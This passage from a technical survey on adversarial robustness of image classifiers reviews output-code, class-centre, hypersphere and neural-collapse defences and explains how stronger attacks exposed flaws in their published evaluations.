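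They also tested the claim that the network is uncertain when it makes mistakes. When the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, the CIFAR-10 network gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.546. Requiring the wrong class to lead by a larger margin raised this to 0.993, above the 0.908 that the network gave the true class on clean pictures. The perturbations grew by a little over 40%, and the attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%.

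### Making the bits more diverse

Well-separated codewords do not guarantee that each bit corresponds to a different task. If the first ten rows of the doubled 16-bit matrix are used as codewords, the first bit is +1 for every class and carries no information. The sixteen columns also form eight pairs, and the two columns in each pair agree on eight of the ten classes. Verma and Swami left the choice of columns for future work.

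*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) made column separation part of the design of its error-correcting neural network (ECNN), which first appeared in 2019. A search procedure looks for a code whose codewords are far apart and whose columns split the classes in different ways. Training then optimises all the bit predictors together, with an added term meant to make them more diverse. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 30 bits, with predictors that shared most of their layers.

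Song and colleagues attacked ECNN with PGD after removing the unstable logarithm and changing the loss, as Tramèr and colleagues had advised. At a budget of 0.04, accuracy was 71.6% for ECNN and 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit defence. The attack was evidently too weak, because Verma and Swami had measured only 51.5% for that defence, even though their budget was apparently smaller, and Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a version of it to less than 5%.

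The ECNN results also contradict each other. In a separate experiment, 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03 reduced the same ECNN design's accuracy to 59.6%. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so the true accuracy at 0.04 cannot be 71.6%.

That experiment also compared ECNN with adversarial training, using networks based on the same 20-layer architecture:

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD, budget 0.03 |
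|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9% |
| Adversarial training | 51.9% |
| ECNN | 59.6% |
| ECNN + adversarial training | 69.4% |

So Song and colleagues did isolate the gain over adversarial training alone, which was 17.5 points. But the attack was so unreliable that this gain could reflect the difficulty of attacking a code as much as any robustness the code provides.

The diversity term is another reason for doubt. When the bit predictors share a last layer, the term rewards each of them for being less certain, which Song and colleagues note amounts to label smoothing. The gains from label smoothing had mostly vanished under longer attacks. In a ten-bit ECNN, removing the diversity term cut accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%.

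### Fully separate networks

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) used a separate, complete network for each bit and random codes with minimum distances of 8, 16 and 32. They attacked 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with several versions of 200-step PGD, including some that removed tanh, used a margin loss or kept any successful attack found at an intermediate step. The table shows the lowest accuracy under these attacks at a budget of 0.031 for networks trained without adversarial training.

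| Early layers | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by groups of four bits | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Shared by pairs of bits | 7.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Separate for every bit | 26.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

Sharing layers removes most of the robustness. When four bits shared their early layers, the number of wrong bits under attack was most often the code's full minimum distance, so the attack was flipping every bit that separated two classes. With separate networks fewer bits failed together. An ensemble of sixteen ordinary classifiers, each predicting all ten classes, had almost no accuracy left, so separate networks without a code did not help. (Voting across the layers of one network, which a later section covers, also depends on the voters not failing together.)

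The results also count against the simple error-correction argument. The 64-bit code corrects fifteen wrong bits and the 16-bit code only three, yet the longer code was slightly less robust with separate networks. Philippon and Gagné suspect that its columns were too similar. Song and colleagues had instead found that sharing layers helped, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 51.1% for separate networks, and attributed the difference to overfitting in the separate networks. The 2023 comparison deserves more weight because its attacks reduced the shared design's accuracy to about the level Tramèr and colleagues had found.

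The 26.4% is better evidence for output codes than any earlier result, but it is still an upper bound. All the attacks used gradients, which excluded Square Attack, and all were untargeted, which excluded the class-by-class targeting that had helped Tramèr and colleagues.

Philippon and Gagné then added adversarial training. Perturbations that fool the whole code leave many individual bits correct, so they attacked each bit separately during training. With five-step training attacks, this gave 44.2% accuracy under PGD and 75.2% on clean images. Training on perturbations aimed at the whole code gave 36.4% under PGD and 78.2% on clean images.

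This shows the benefit of attacking bits separately, but it does not isolate the benefit of the code, because the experiment did not include an adversarially trained ordinary network for comparison. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a different and larger architecture, has almost the same accuracy on RobustBench. The code, which requires sixteen networks, would have to beat that kind of baseline under equally thorough testing.

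### Learning the codewords

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, August 2025) proposed learning the codewords from the data. The network is first trained to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture, with a penalty that keeps different bits from behaving alike. The average code of each class then becomes its codeword, and further training moves the codewords apart. One version continues to update the codewords during this stage, while another takes the finished codewords and trains a new network on them from scratch. Simplex class centres, covered in the next section, also give each class a fixed target point.

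On CIFAR-10, the version that updates its codewords had 90.28% clean accuracy and 40.77% accuracy against a single-step attack, but only 3.21% against PGD. Retraining from scratch raised accuracy against PGD to 14.51% and lowered clean accuracy to 84.28%. On traffic signs, the retrained network had 12.96% accuracy against PGD, but its clean accuracy was 57.85%, compared with 92% for an ordinary network.

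Chou and Chen tested only those two attacks, did not state the budget, and did not adapt either attack to the code. They left combining learned codes with adversarial training for future work, so their experiments do not show whether the codes would make an adversarially trained network more robust.

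## Giving each class its own region of feature space

Where an output code assigns each class a string of bits, a related family of defences assigns it a region of feature space and trains the network to put every picture of the class there. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples mainly to the "close proximity" of different classes in feature space. If the features of cats lie next to those of dogs, a small change to a cat picture can move its features across the boundary. Packing each class tightly and moving the classes apart should force an attacker to make a larger change.

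### Fixed centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose a centre μ_i for each class before training begins. They then replace cross-entropy with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which for a picture with penultimate features h and true class y is

½ · ‖h − μ_y‖²

The centres are fixed and all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments. The network assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest centre. Fixing the centres prevents all the features and centres from shrinking to zero. An older centre loss, which learned the centres during training, needed cross-entropy alongside it to prevent this.

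Pang and colleagues start their case for the loss from a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning. A designer who cannot collect more examples can still pack the features of the existing ones more densely. Pang and colleagues argue that dense regions would give the network enough examples locally to learn a robust classifier.

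Cross-entropy works against this because it keeps falling as the differences between logits grow, so features tend to drift outwards and spread thinly. The centre loss is smallest at the centre itself. According to their analysis, the density of training features around a point with loss C is proportional to

N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N_k is the number of training pictures in class k, p_k describes how the loss values are distributed within the class, and d is the number of features. As the loss approaches zero, the density grows without limit. With the softmax losses they analyse, the density depends instead on the number of pictures that share both a true class and a strongest rival class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes that is fewer than two pictures on average, compared with about 1,300 for a whole class.

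### Where to put the centres

To separate the classes as widely as possible, Pang and colleagues choose the centres that make the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. The best angle follows from a short calculation. Take K centres of length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖Σ μ_i‖² = K + Σ_{i≠j} μ_i · μ_j

The last sum has K(K − 1) terms, so their average is at least −1/(K − 1). The largest term is at least as big as the average, so some pair of centres has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) or more. No arrangement can therefore do better than giving every pair exactly this value.

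An arrangement that achieves it is easy to build. Start with K vectors at right angles, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Subtract their mean, which leaves vectors of squared length 1 − 1/K with inner products of −1/K. The cosine is then −(1/K)/(1 − 1/K) = −1/(K − 1), and rescaling restores the length to 1. The result is a simplex arrangement: a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four. (Ordinary training can also produce this arrangement, as the next section explains.)

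With two classes the centres point in opposite directions. With ten, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle 96.4 degrees. The distance between two centres of length 10 is then

10 · √(2 + 2/9) = 14.9

compared with 14.1 for centres at right angles, a gain of only 5.4%. With a hundred classes the gain is 0.5%. Even this small advantage depends on measuring length from the origin. Subtracting the mean does not change the distances between the vectors, so the right-angled centres already form a simplex, and making them 5.4% longer gives the same separation.

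Pang and colleagues compared simplex centres with random centres on the same sphere. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy + learned centres | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Simplex centres with softmax | 92.4% | 9.7% |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Centre loss, simplex centres | 92.7% | 24.8% |
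| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training, centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% |

The order of the first five rows fits the density argument. Random centres already give most of the gain, which Pang and colleagues attribute to density alone. The simplex adds another 6.4 points. But the attack was not strong, since it left the network trained with cross-entropy with 3.6% accuracy, and better attacks reduce such networks to zero.

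### Learned centres at several depths

Mustafa and colleagues let the network learn its centres and apply the same pressure at several layers. Writing w_j for the centre of class j and K for the number of classes, their prototype conformity loss for one picture is

‖h − w_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖h − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ )

The first term pulls the features towards their own class's centre. The other two push the features away from other classes' centres and push the centres away from each other. Training uses cross-entropy alone for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, then adds this loss at three depths of a 110-layer network for another 300 passes.

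The loss has no lower limit. If every picture's features lie exactly at its class centre and all the centres are a distance a apart, the loss is −2a. Doubling the features and centres lowers the loss to −4a, even though the relative positions and the decisions stay the same. This is the scaling problem from the opening section.

*Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, a longer version of the work, squares all the distances, which creates another problem. The gradient with respect to h becomes

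2 · ( average of the other centres − w_y )

because the terms containing h cancel. The push is the same wherever the picture lies, so this version does not pull features towards their centre at all. It drives every picture of a class in one fixed direction, and any clustering has to come from cross-entropy or from limits elsewhere in the training.

Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.03 without adversarial training, and 46.7% with it. Applying the loss at more depths in the network seemed to help. Accuracy was 13.6% with the loss at only the deepest of the three places, 20.7% at two and 27.2% at all three. They also checked for gradient masking. Attacks with many steps worked better than single-step ones, white-box attacks worked better than transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. Accuracy barely changed when they attacked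 the combined training loss.

The attacks in these checks were short, except for Carlini and Wagner's, which ran for 1,000 steps. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started at its clean value could change by the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. An attack this short has little chance to correct an early step in the wrong direction.

### Several clusters per class, and clouds instead of points

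ClusTR, from *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020), gives each class several clusters. It first trains the network with cross-entropy until its accuracy is reasonable, then switches to the Magnet loss from *Metric Learning with Adaptive Density Discrimination* (2015). This loss pulls features toward the clusters of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes, and the clusters are updated throughout training. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* argues theoretically that a classifier based on clusters has a radius around each input within which its answer cannot change, so better clustering should enlarge this radius without using attacks during training.

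Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, aim for a cloud of a fixed shape around each centre. Their network has one output per class, and the target for class i is a Gaussian distribution centred at 70 on axis i and at 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. These centres are at right angles to each other and 99 apart. For each class in a training batch, the method computes the mean m and covariance matrix S of the outputs and minimises

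−log|S| − D + tr(S) + ‖m − 70·e_i‖²

where D is the number of classes, tr(S) is the sum of the variances and e_i is the unit vector along axis i. The expression is twice the KL divergence between two Gaussians, and it is zero when the outputs have the target mean and covariance. A further term discourages outliers by penalising heavy tails.

Ali and colleagues claim about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against five steps of PGD at a budget of 0.04. This is hard to believe, because the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% even at a smaller budget. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left only about 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.02. Its doing more damage than PGD with half the budget is a classic symptom of gradient masking, though the two tests may have used different networks. They did not run AutoAttack.

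### Stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss in 2020 and found unusual logits, with the largest usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry explains this pattern if each logit is the negative squared distance to a class centre. An image whose features lie exactly on its own class's centre would have a logit of 0 for that class and about −222 for every other class, because the centres are 14.9 apart. Softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

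Dividing the logits by a large constant, the remedy that had worked against defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The successful attack ignored softmax and minimised

‖h − μ_i‖²

for each wrong class i in turn, which pulls the picture's features straight towards a rival centre. At a budget of 0.031 it left less than 0.5% accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues say that the original evaluation attacked through cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe adapting their attacks to the centre loss. Their targeted attack minimised the same squared distance and still left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The results most likely differ because Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes on every picture, while a standard targeted attack tries one.

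The untargeted version of the attack had a more basic flaw. It maximised the feature's distance from the centre of the picture's own class, but a feature can move far from that centre without approaching any other class. For example, if a cat picture's feature moves outwards along the line from the origin through the cat centre, the attack's loss rises indefinitely while the network still classifies the picture as a cat.

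In the same paper, Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation of each picture that fooled the network, and the result should have raised doubts. The average Euclidean (ℓ2) length of these perturbations was 0.07 for an ordinary network, 0.17 with the centre loss and 0.68 with adversarial training. The centre loss seemed to make attacks somewhat harder, but 0.17 is only about a third of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

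Tests with AutoAttack confirmed the failure and showed that prototype conformity fails too. The next table shows the accuracy Croce and Hein measured for three networks at 8/255, under three of AutoAttack's four parts and under all four together.

| Network | Clean | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
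| Centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Centre loss, second network | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |

The first network is the one in the opening section that resisted one attack almost completely and failed completely against another. Its 93.52% clean accuracy suggests that it was trained without attacks. The third network's claimed 55.0% matches the figure for the adversarially trained network in the earlier table.

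Prototype conformity failed differently, with its accuracy falling to 8.16% under an ordinary cross-entropy attack run for longer. Most of its apparent robustness to PGD therefore came from stopping the attack too soon. It is unclear from RobustBench whether this network was adversarially trained. If it was, the result is even worse, because adversarial training alone gives more than 40%.

RobustBench also lists ClusTR, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, no better than ordinary training on the same architecture.

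### Why separated classes were still easy to reach

These losses control where the training pictures are in feature space but not how quickly the features change when a picture changes. The inequality between margin and sensitivity from the opening section depends on both.

Mustafa and colleagues argue that if no perturbation within the budget can move a picture's features by more than λ, and features of different classes are always more than 2λ apart, then the regions an attacker can reach from different classes do not overlap. That is correct, but their loss only increases the distance between classes. It does not keep λ small, so λ can grow at the same rate as that distance.

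Separation can even force sensitivity up. Suppose that training has worked perfectly, so every cat sits on the cat centre and every dog on the dog centre, a distance D away. A perturbed cat becomes a dog only after its features have moved at least D/2. If the features have Lipschitz constant L, the perturbation must have a length of at least D/(2L). But the network also has to carry its features the full distance D between a cat picture x and a dog picture x′, so L is at least D/‖x − x′‖. Substituting this gives

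guaranteed radius = D/(2L) ≤ ½ · ‖x − x′‖

and D has disappeared. If the closest cat and dog pictures are 5 apart, the guarantee cannot exceed 2.5, whether the centres are 15 or 150 apart. A network could approach this limit by changing its features evenly along the way from cat to dog. Nothing in the losses favours that over a sudden jump just outside the training pictures, which would fit the training set equally well.

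The density argument has the same gap. When the centre loss pulls the features of 5,000 cat pictures towards one point, each picture gains thousands of close neighbours in feature space, but the pictures are no closer together in pixel space, where the attacker works. The network has not been trained on any of the perturbed copies between them. A network that memorised its training set could reach an arbitrarily high density without learning anything about those copies. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of example pictures, which packing their features together does not increase.

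Training with the centre loss produced the densest features, by design, and the highest accuracy under the original attack among the networks trained without adversarial examples, but accuracy fell below 0.5% under a better attack. Density may still help when added to adversarial training, because the loss then also covers perturbed pictures and pulls their features towards the right centre.

### Fixing the lengths and comparing the angles

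*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) was designed for use with adversarial training from the start. It removes the constant b_i from the last layer and scales both the penultimate features and the weight vector of each class to length 1. The logit for class i is then cos θ_i, the cosine of the angle between the two. During training, the method subtracts a margin m from the true class's cosine and multiplies everything by a constant s before applying softmax:

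−log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023), which builds on the method, describes s as an aid to numerical stability.

Suppose that the cat photograph has cosines of 0.6 with cat, 0.4 with dog and 0.1 with lorry, and that s is 15. Without a margin, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, so training on the picture changes the network little. Subtracting a margin of m = 0.2 from the cat cosine makes it equal to the dog cosine. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.50, and training keeps turning the features towards "cat". The margin applies only in training; in use, the network chooses the class with the largest cosine.

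Normalising the lengths closes the loophole in prototype conformity, because doubling the features no longer changes any logit. But the direction of the features can still shift quickly when the picture changes, especially if the features were short before normalisation. Adversarial training has to limit this sensitivity, and here it uses the normalised network both to construct the attacks and to learn from them.

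The table compares RobustBench's results for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. In the names of the wide networks, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| PGD with early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
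| Metric learning | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | 47.41% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Centre loss | ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 43.48% |

The first two rows are the best comparison because they use the same architecture. Hypersphere embedding leads by 0.32 points, or 32 of the 10,000 test images, but has slightly lower clean accuracy. A lead that small could be due to chance or to some other detail of the training.

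*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. This loss compares three pictures and penalises the network unless the first is closer in feature space to a picture of its own class than to one of another class, by a set margin. The resulting network scores 3.4 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. But early stopping alone would probably reach about 52.7% at this width, according to the rough estimate in the section on TRADES, so the older network is too weak a baseline to show that the triplet loss caused the gain.

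The centre loss can't be compared directly with the other rows because it was tested on a smaller network. The best available baseline is Pang and colleagues' own network trained with cross-entropy, which had 53.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.0% for the centre loss. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 11.5 points below the claimed figure for the centre loss, 3.0 points below for Mądry and colleagues' network, and 4.6 points below for PGD with early stopping. If the cross-entropy baseline lost about as much as the last two, it would score between 49% and 51%, well above the centre loss. This is only an estimate, because nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on that baseline, but it suggests that the centre loss made adversarial training worse.

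The results for individual attacks in the earlier table also suggest that the centre loss still masks gradients after adversarial training. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the targeted ratio loss lowers the centre-loss network's accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for Mądry and colleagues' network and 3.6 points for PGD with early stopping. The original paper reports a similarly odd result for a centre-loss network trained on targeted attacks. When the budget doubled to 16/255, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%, while the matching cross-entropy network fell from 47.8% to 16.0%.

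## When classes arrange themselves: neural collapse and robustness

The simplex arrangement that Pang and colleagues imposed on their networks can also appear without being imposed, as Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*. A large classifier usually stops making mistakes on its training pictures well before its training loss reaches zero. If training continues past that point, the penultimate features settle into a very regular pattern, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse.

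Write μ_c for the average feature vector of the training pictures in class c, μ for the average over all K classes, and w_c for the last layer's weight vector for class c. Four things then happen together:

- The features of every training picture in a class shrink towards μ_c.
- The centred class means, μ_c − μ, approach a simplex arrangement.
- The weight vectors w_c line up with the centred class means.
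- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

The last of these follows from the others. For a picture with features h,

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ)·(μ_c − μ) + ‖μ_c − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the third when the class means form a simplex. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the largest product (h − μ)·(μ_c − μ). Since w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ, that class also has the largest logit, provided the constants b_c compensate for the shift by μ.

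Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, measures the shrinking with

(1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, and it reaches zero at full collapse. Doubling all the features leaves it unchanged.

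### Why collapse looked protective

Papyan and colleagues claimed that neural collapse helps a network resist adversarial attacks. They used information theory to show that a simplex is the best arrangement of class means once the spread within classes has nearly vanished. The intuition is the same as for the imposed centres in the previous section. An attacker must move an input's features further when the classes are as far apart as possible.

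Kothapalli's review repeats the claim in passing and supports it with earlier work, mostly on margins and compact features. One cited method constrains the weights of the hidden layers and did improve robustness. But that constraint limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, which neural collapse does not do.

The theory of why collapse happens can't fill this gap. Most of it uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vectors as free variables that training can place anywhere. This makes the mathematics tractable by disconnecting the features from the earlier layers and the picture. The model has no pixels to perturb, so a proof that the simplex minimises the loss doesn't show how easily an attacker can move a picture's features away from their vertex.

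### What an attack does to the simplex

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the claim directly. They trained two convolutional networks, an 18-layer ResNet and an 11-layer VGG, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the networks to fit every training picture, and attacked with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They repeated each run three times and tracked all four properties throughout training, on clean and perturbed training pictures.

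With ordinary training, the features of clean images collapsed as expected. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the pattern. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, and the features of the perturbed images, grouped by true class, no longer formed a simplex or tight clusters.

The comparison with noise is informative because, on a CIFAR image, the typical Euclidean length of this noise equals the maximum length the attack allows. A random perturbation of that length leaves the features close to their vertex, while an adversarial one moves them out of the class.

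Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked pictures by the class the network now predicted. The group averages pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean class means, though their lengths varied. An attacked picture of a cat that the network classifies as a dog therefore lands close to the direction of the dog vertex. They call this "cluster leaping".

The attack only raises the loss on the true class, so it could have left the features between classes. They probably end up near a single wrong class because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so once one becomes more probable than the others, nearly all the remaining steps push the features towards it.

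Untargeted attacks send different numbers of pictures to each class, which distorts the measures of collapse. To avoid this, Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one in the list, and the last towards the first, and it succeeded on every picture. The averages of the attacked groups again had the equal, maximal angles of a simplex, closely aligned with the original one. However, the averages differed in length, and the pictures within each group stayed scattered.

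So an ordinary network can reach the supposedly ideal geometry on its training pictures and still misclassify every one of them under a short, standard attack. The vertices were as far apart as the simplex allows, but the attack still crossed that distance within its budget. As the previous section explained, separation guarantees nothing unless sensitivity is also controlled, and here the separation came from ordinary training rather than a specially designed loss function. The collapse also does not extend to the test set, as earlier work had found and Su and colleagues confirmed.

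### Robust networks with and without collapse

When Su and colleagues instead used adversarial training until the networks classified all clean and attacked training pictures correctly, the features of both sets formed a simplex, and the two simplexes coincided. The attacked features remained more spread out around the vertices than the clean ones. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean was robust on these networks too. Training with smaller attack budgets, from 2/255 to 6/255, gave results between those for ordinary training and those for 8/255.

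The angle between the clean and the attacked class means first grew during training and then shrank to almost nothing. Su and colleagues attribute the initial growth to the network's low accuracy at the start. Before clear clusters exist, an attack has none to disrupt, and it becomes more effective as they form. Later in training, the network learns to keep attacks from shifting the pictures' features.

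Networks trained with TRADES can be robust without forming two matching simplexes. On all three datasets, both parts of the TRADES loss also fell to nearly zero, but the spread within classes stayed roughly ten times larger than with adversarial training, and the class means never approached a simplex. In the tests by Kanai and colleagues described earlier, a TRADES network was more robust than an adversarially trained one of the same depth, so the lack of collapse evidently did not reduce its robustness.

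A perfect pair of simplexes on the training pictures also does not carry over to new pictures. These networks had robust accuracy below 40% on test pictures, and the features of the attacked test pictures formed no simplex. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set rose a little while the features moved further from the simplex arrangement. Together, the experiments show that collapse on clean training pictures is not sufficient for robustness, and that collapse is not necessary for it. When the simplex survives an attack, the most likely explanation is that the network learned during adversarial training to map attacked pictures to the same places as clean ones.

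### Early layers

Su and colleagues also measured collapse inside the networks. With ordinary training, the features of clean inputs become steadily more clustered with each layer. The features of attacked inputs are about as clustered as those of clean inputs in the early layers, but less clustered in the later ones.

Su and colleagues built a simple classifier at each layer, which assigns a picture to the class with the nearest average feature vector. In the early layers of ordinary networks, these classifiers correctly labelled about 40% of the attacked pictures in both the training and test data. The networks' own outputs got none of the attacked training pictures right. The early-layer classifiers also scored higher than the corresponding ones in adversarially trained networks, but Su and colleagues warn that the scores are not directly comparable because each network was attacked with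 perturbations computed against it.

The 40% does not measure white-box robustness, because the attack targeted the final output, not the early-layer classifiers. In that respect it resembles a transfer attack. An attacker who knew that the prediction came from an early layer would compute gradients through that layer, and Su and colleagues did not run that test. Their result does show that a perturbation can wreck the final features while leaving the early ones fairly intact. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the subject of the next section, is designed to exploit such differences between layers.

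### Building the simplex into a classifier of 3D shapes

Researchers have kept trying to use neural collapse as a defence despite Su and colleagues' findings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to point clouds in *3D-ANC*. A point cloud represents an object as a set of points in space, which an attacker can shift, add to or delete. On the ModelNet40 dataset, which has 40 classes of objects such as chairs and tables, they found that the features of different classes overlapped even without an attack, and they took this overlap to be the weakness that attacks exploit.

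Their method replaces the last layer with fixed weight vectors that already form a simplex. If w is the vector of the true class and h the features, training minimises

(w·h − q)² / (2q)

where q is the product of the largest lengths allowed for w and h. The loss reaches zero when h points along w at full length. Two additions deal with the peculiarities of the data. The simplex may rotate as a whole during training, because the classes are very unequal in size (about 900 chairs, but fewer than a tenth as many bowls). A further term pulls each picture's features towards the mean of its own class and pushes them away from the nearest other mean, to separate similar objects such as desks and tables.

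The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 for three networks, first with ordinary training and then with 3D-ANC. The last two columns are averages over five common attacks and over four attacks designed to preserve the object's shape.

| Network | Clean | Five common attacks | Four shape-preserving attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.2% → 87.1% | 39.5% → 78.8% | 24.7% → 63.6% |
| DGCNN | 88.9% → 90.9% | 27.2% → 80.9% | 22.5% → 54.8% |
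| PCT | 89.6% → 91.0% | 47.5% → 77.3% | 32.3% → 56.8% |

The fixed simplex accounts for most of the improvement. On DGCNN, it added 47.5 of the 53.7 points gained under the common attacks. Clean accuracy rose slightly on all three networks, but PointNet lost 4.5 points on a second dataset.

Averages overstate a defence's robustness, though, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Two of the shape-preserving attacks reduced the defended DGCNN's accuracy to 31.9% and 28.4%. Against the first, an existing defence that cleans the input with a diffusion model kept accuracy at 61.4%.

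The individual results also look inconsistent. IFGM, one of the common attacks, left 84.3% accuracy with a perturbation limit of 0.5, while the attack that left 28.4% had a limit of only 0.08. Both ran for 100 steps. If the two limits are measured in the same way, IFGM could have used every perturbation that the other attack found, and its result overstates robustness by about 56 points. The limits may use different norms, so this is not proof, but it is a reason to suspect that the common attacks missed adversarial examples.

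Adversarial training was a weak baseline in this study. It consisted of fine-tuning on IFGM examples, and on PointNet it averaged 25.3% accuracy, lower than with no defence. Even against IFGM itself, its accuracy was only 15.1%. 3D-ANC's wide margin over this baseline is therefore little evidence of how it compares with a well-trained robust network.

Huang and colleagues also remove outlying points from each cloud before classification. This step alone raised DGCNN's average from 27.2% to 31.4%, so it cannot explain the whole gain. However, it complicates gradient-based attacks, and they report no attack adapted to the outlier removal or to the simplex.

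For vectors of fixed length, maximising w·h is the same as minimising ‖h − w‖², so 3D-ANC trains towards much the same target as Pang and colleagues' centre loss with simplex centres. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 0.5% by pulling the features towards each wrong centre in turn. This targeted attack is an obvious one to try on 3D-ANC, but Huang and colleagues used only untargeted attacks. Until somebody tries it, 3D-ANC's figures are best read as results against those untargeted attacks.

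### A block of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, propose a different geometry. They object that in a simplex every class uses all the feature dimensions together, and they give each class a block of its own instead. With 512 penultimate features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the remaining twelve belong to none. Training adds a penalty to cross-entropy for activity outside the true class's block:

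λ · (1/|O_y|) · Σ_{j in O_y} h_j²

Here O_y is the set of features outside the block of class y, |O_y| is the number of features in that set, and λ is 3. There is no restriction on how a class uses the features within its block.

The new block arrangement is similar to the old simplex one. If every class stays within its own block, the class means are at right angles to each other. If they also have equal lengths, subtracting their common average turns them into an exact simplex, like the one constructed in the previous section. Block structure fixes which features each class uses and leaves room for variety within a class, but it doesn't move the class means further apart.

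Samanta and colleagues derive a guarantee from it. Suppose that the features h of a picture lie entirely in the block of class y, and that each weight vector lies in its own class's block. The logit of any rival k, ignoring the constants b_i, is then w_k·h = 0. A change δ in the features makes k overtake y only if (w_k − w_y)·δ exceeds w_y·h, which requires

‖δ‖ > w_y·h / ‖w_y − w_k‖

With weight vectors of length 1 and features of length 10 pointing along w_y, the change must be longer than 10/√2, or 7.07.

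They call this certified robustness, but δ is a change in the features, while an attacker changes pixels. For the guarantee to apply to images, the method would need to bound how far a small change in the pixels can move the features, and it doesn't. The penalty also doesn't limit how large the features inside the true class's block can grow, which brings back the scaling problem from the opening section.

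The experiments match this analysis. The penalty reshaped the features of an 18-layer network. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.77 to 2.44. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the clusters were tighter and the share of inactive features rose from under 2% to about 28%.

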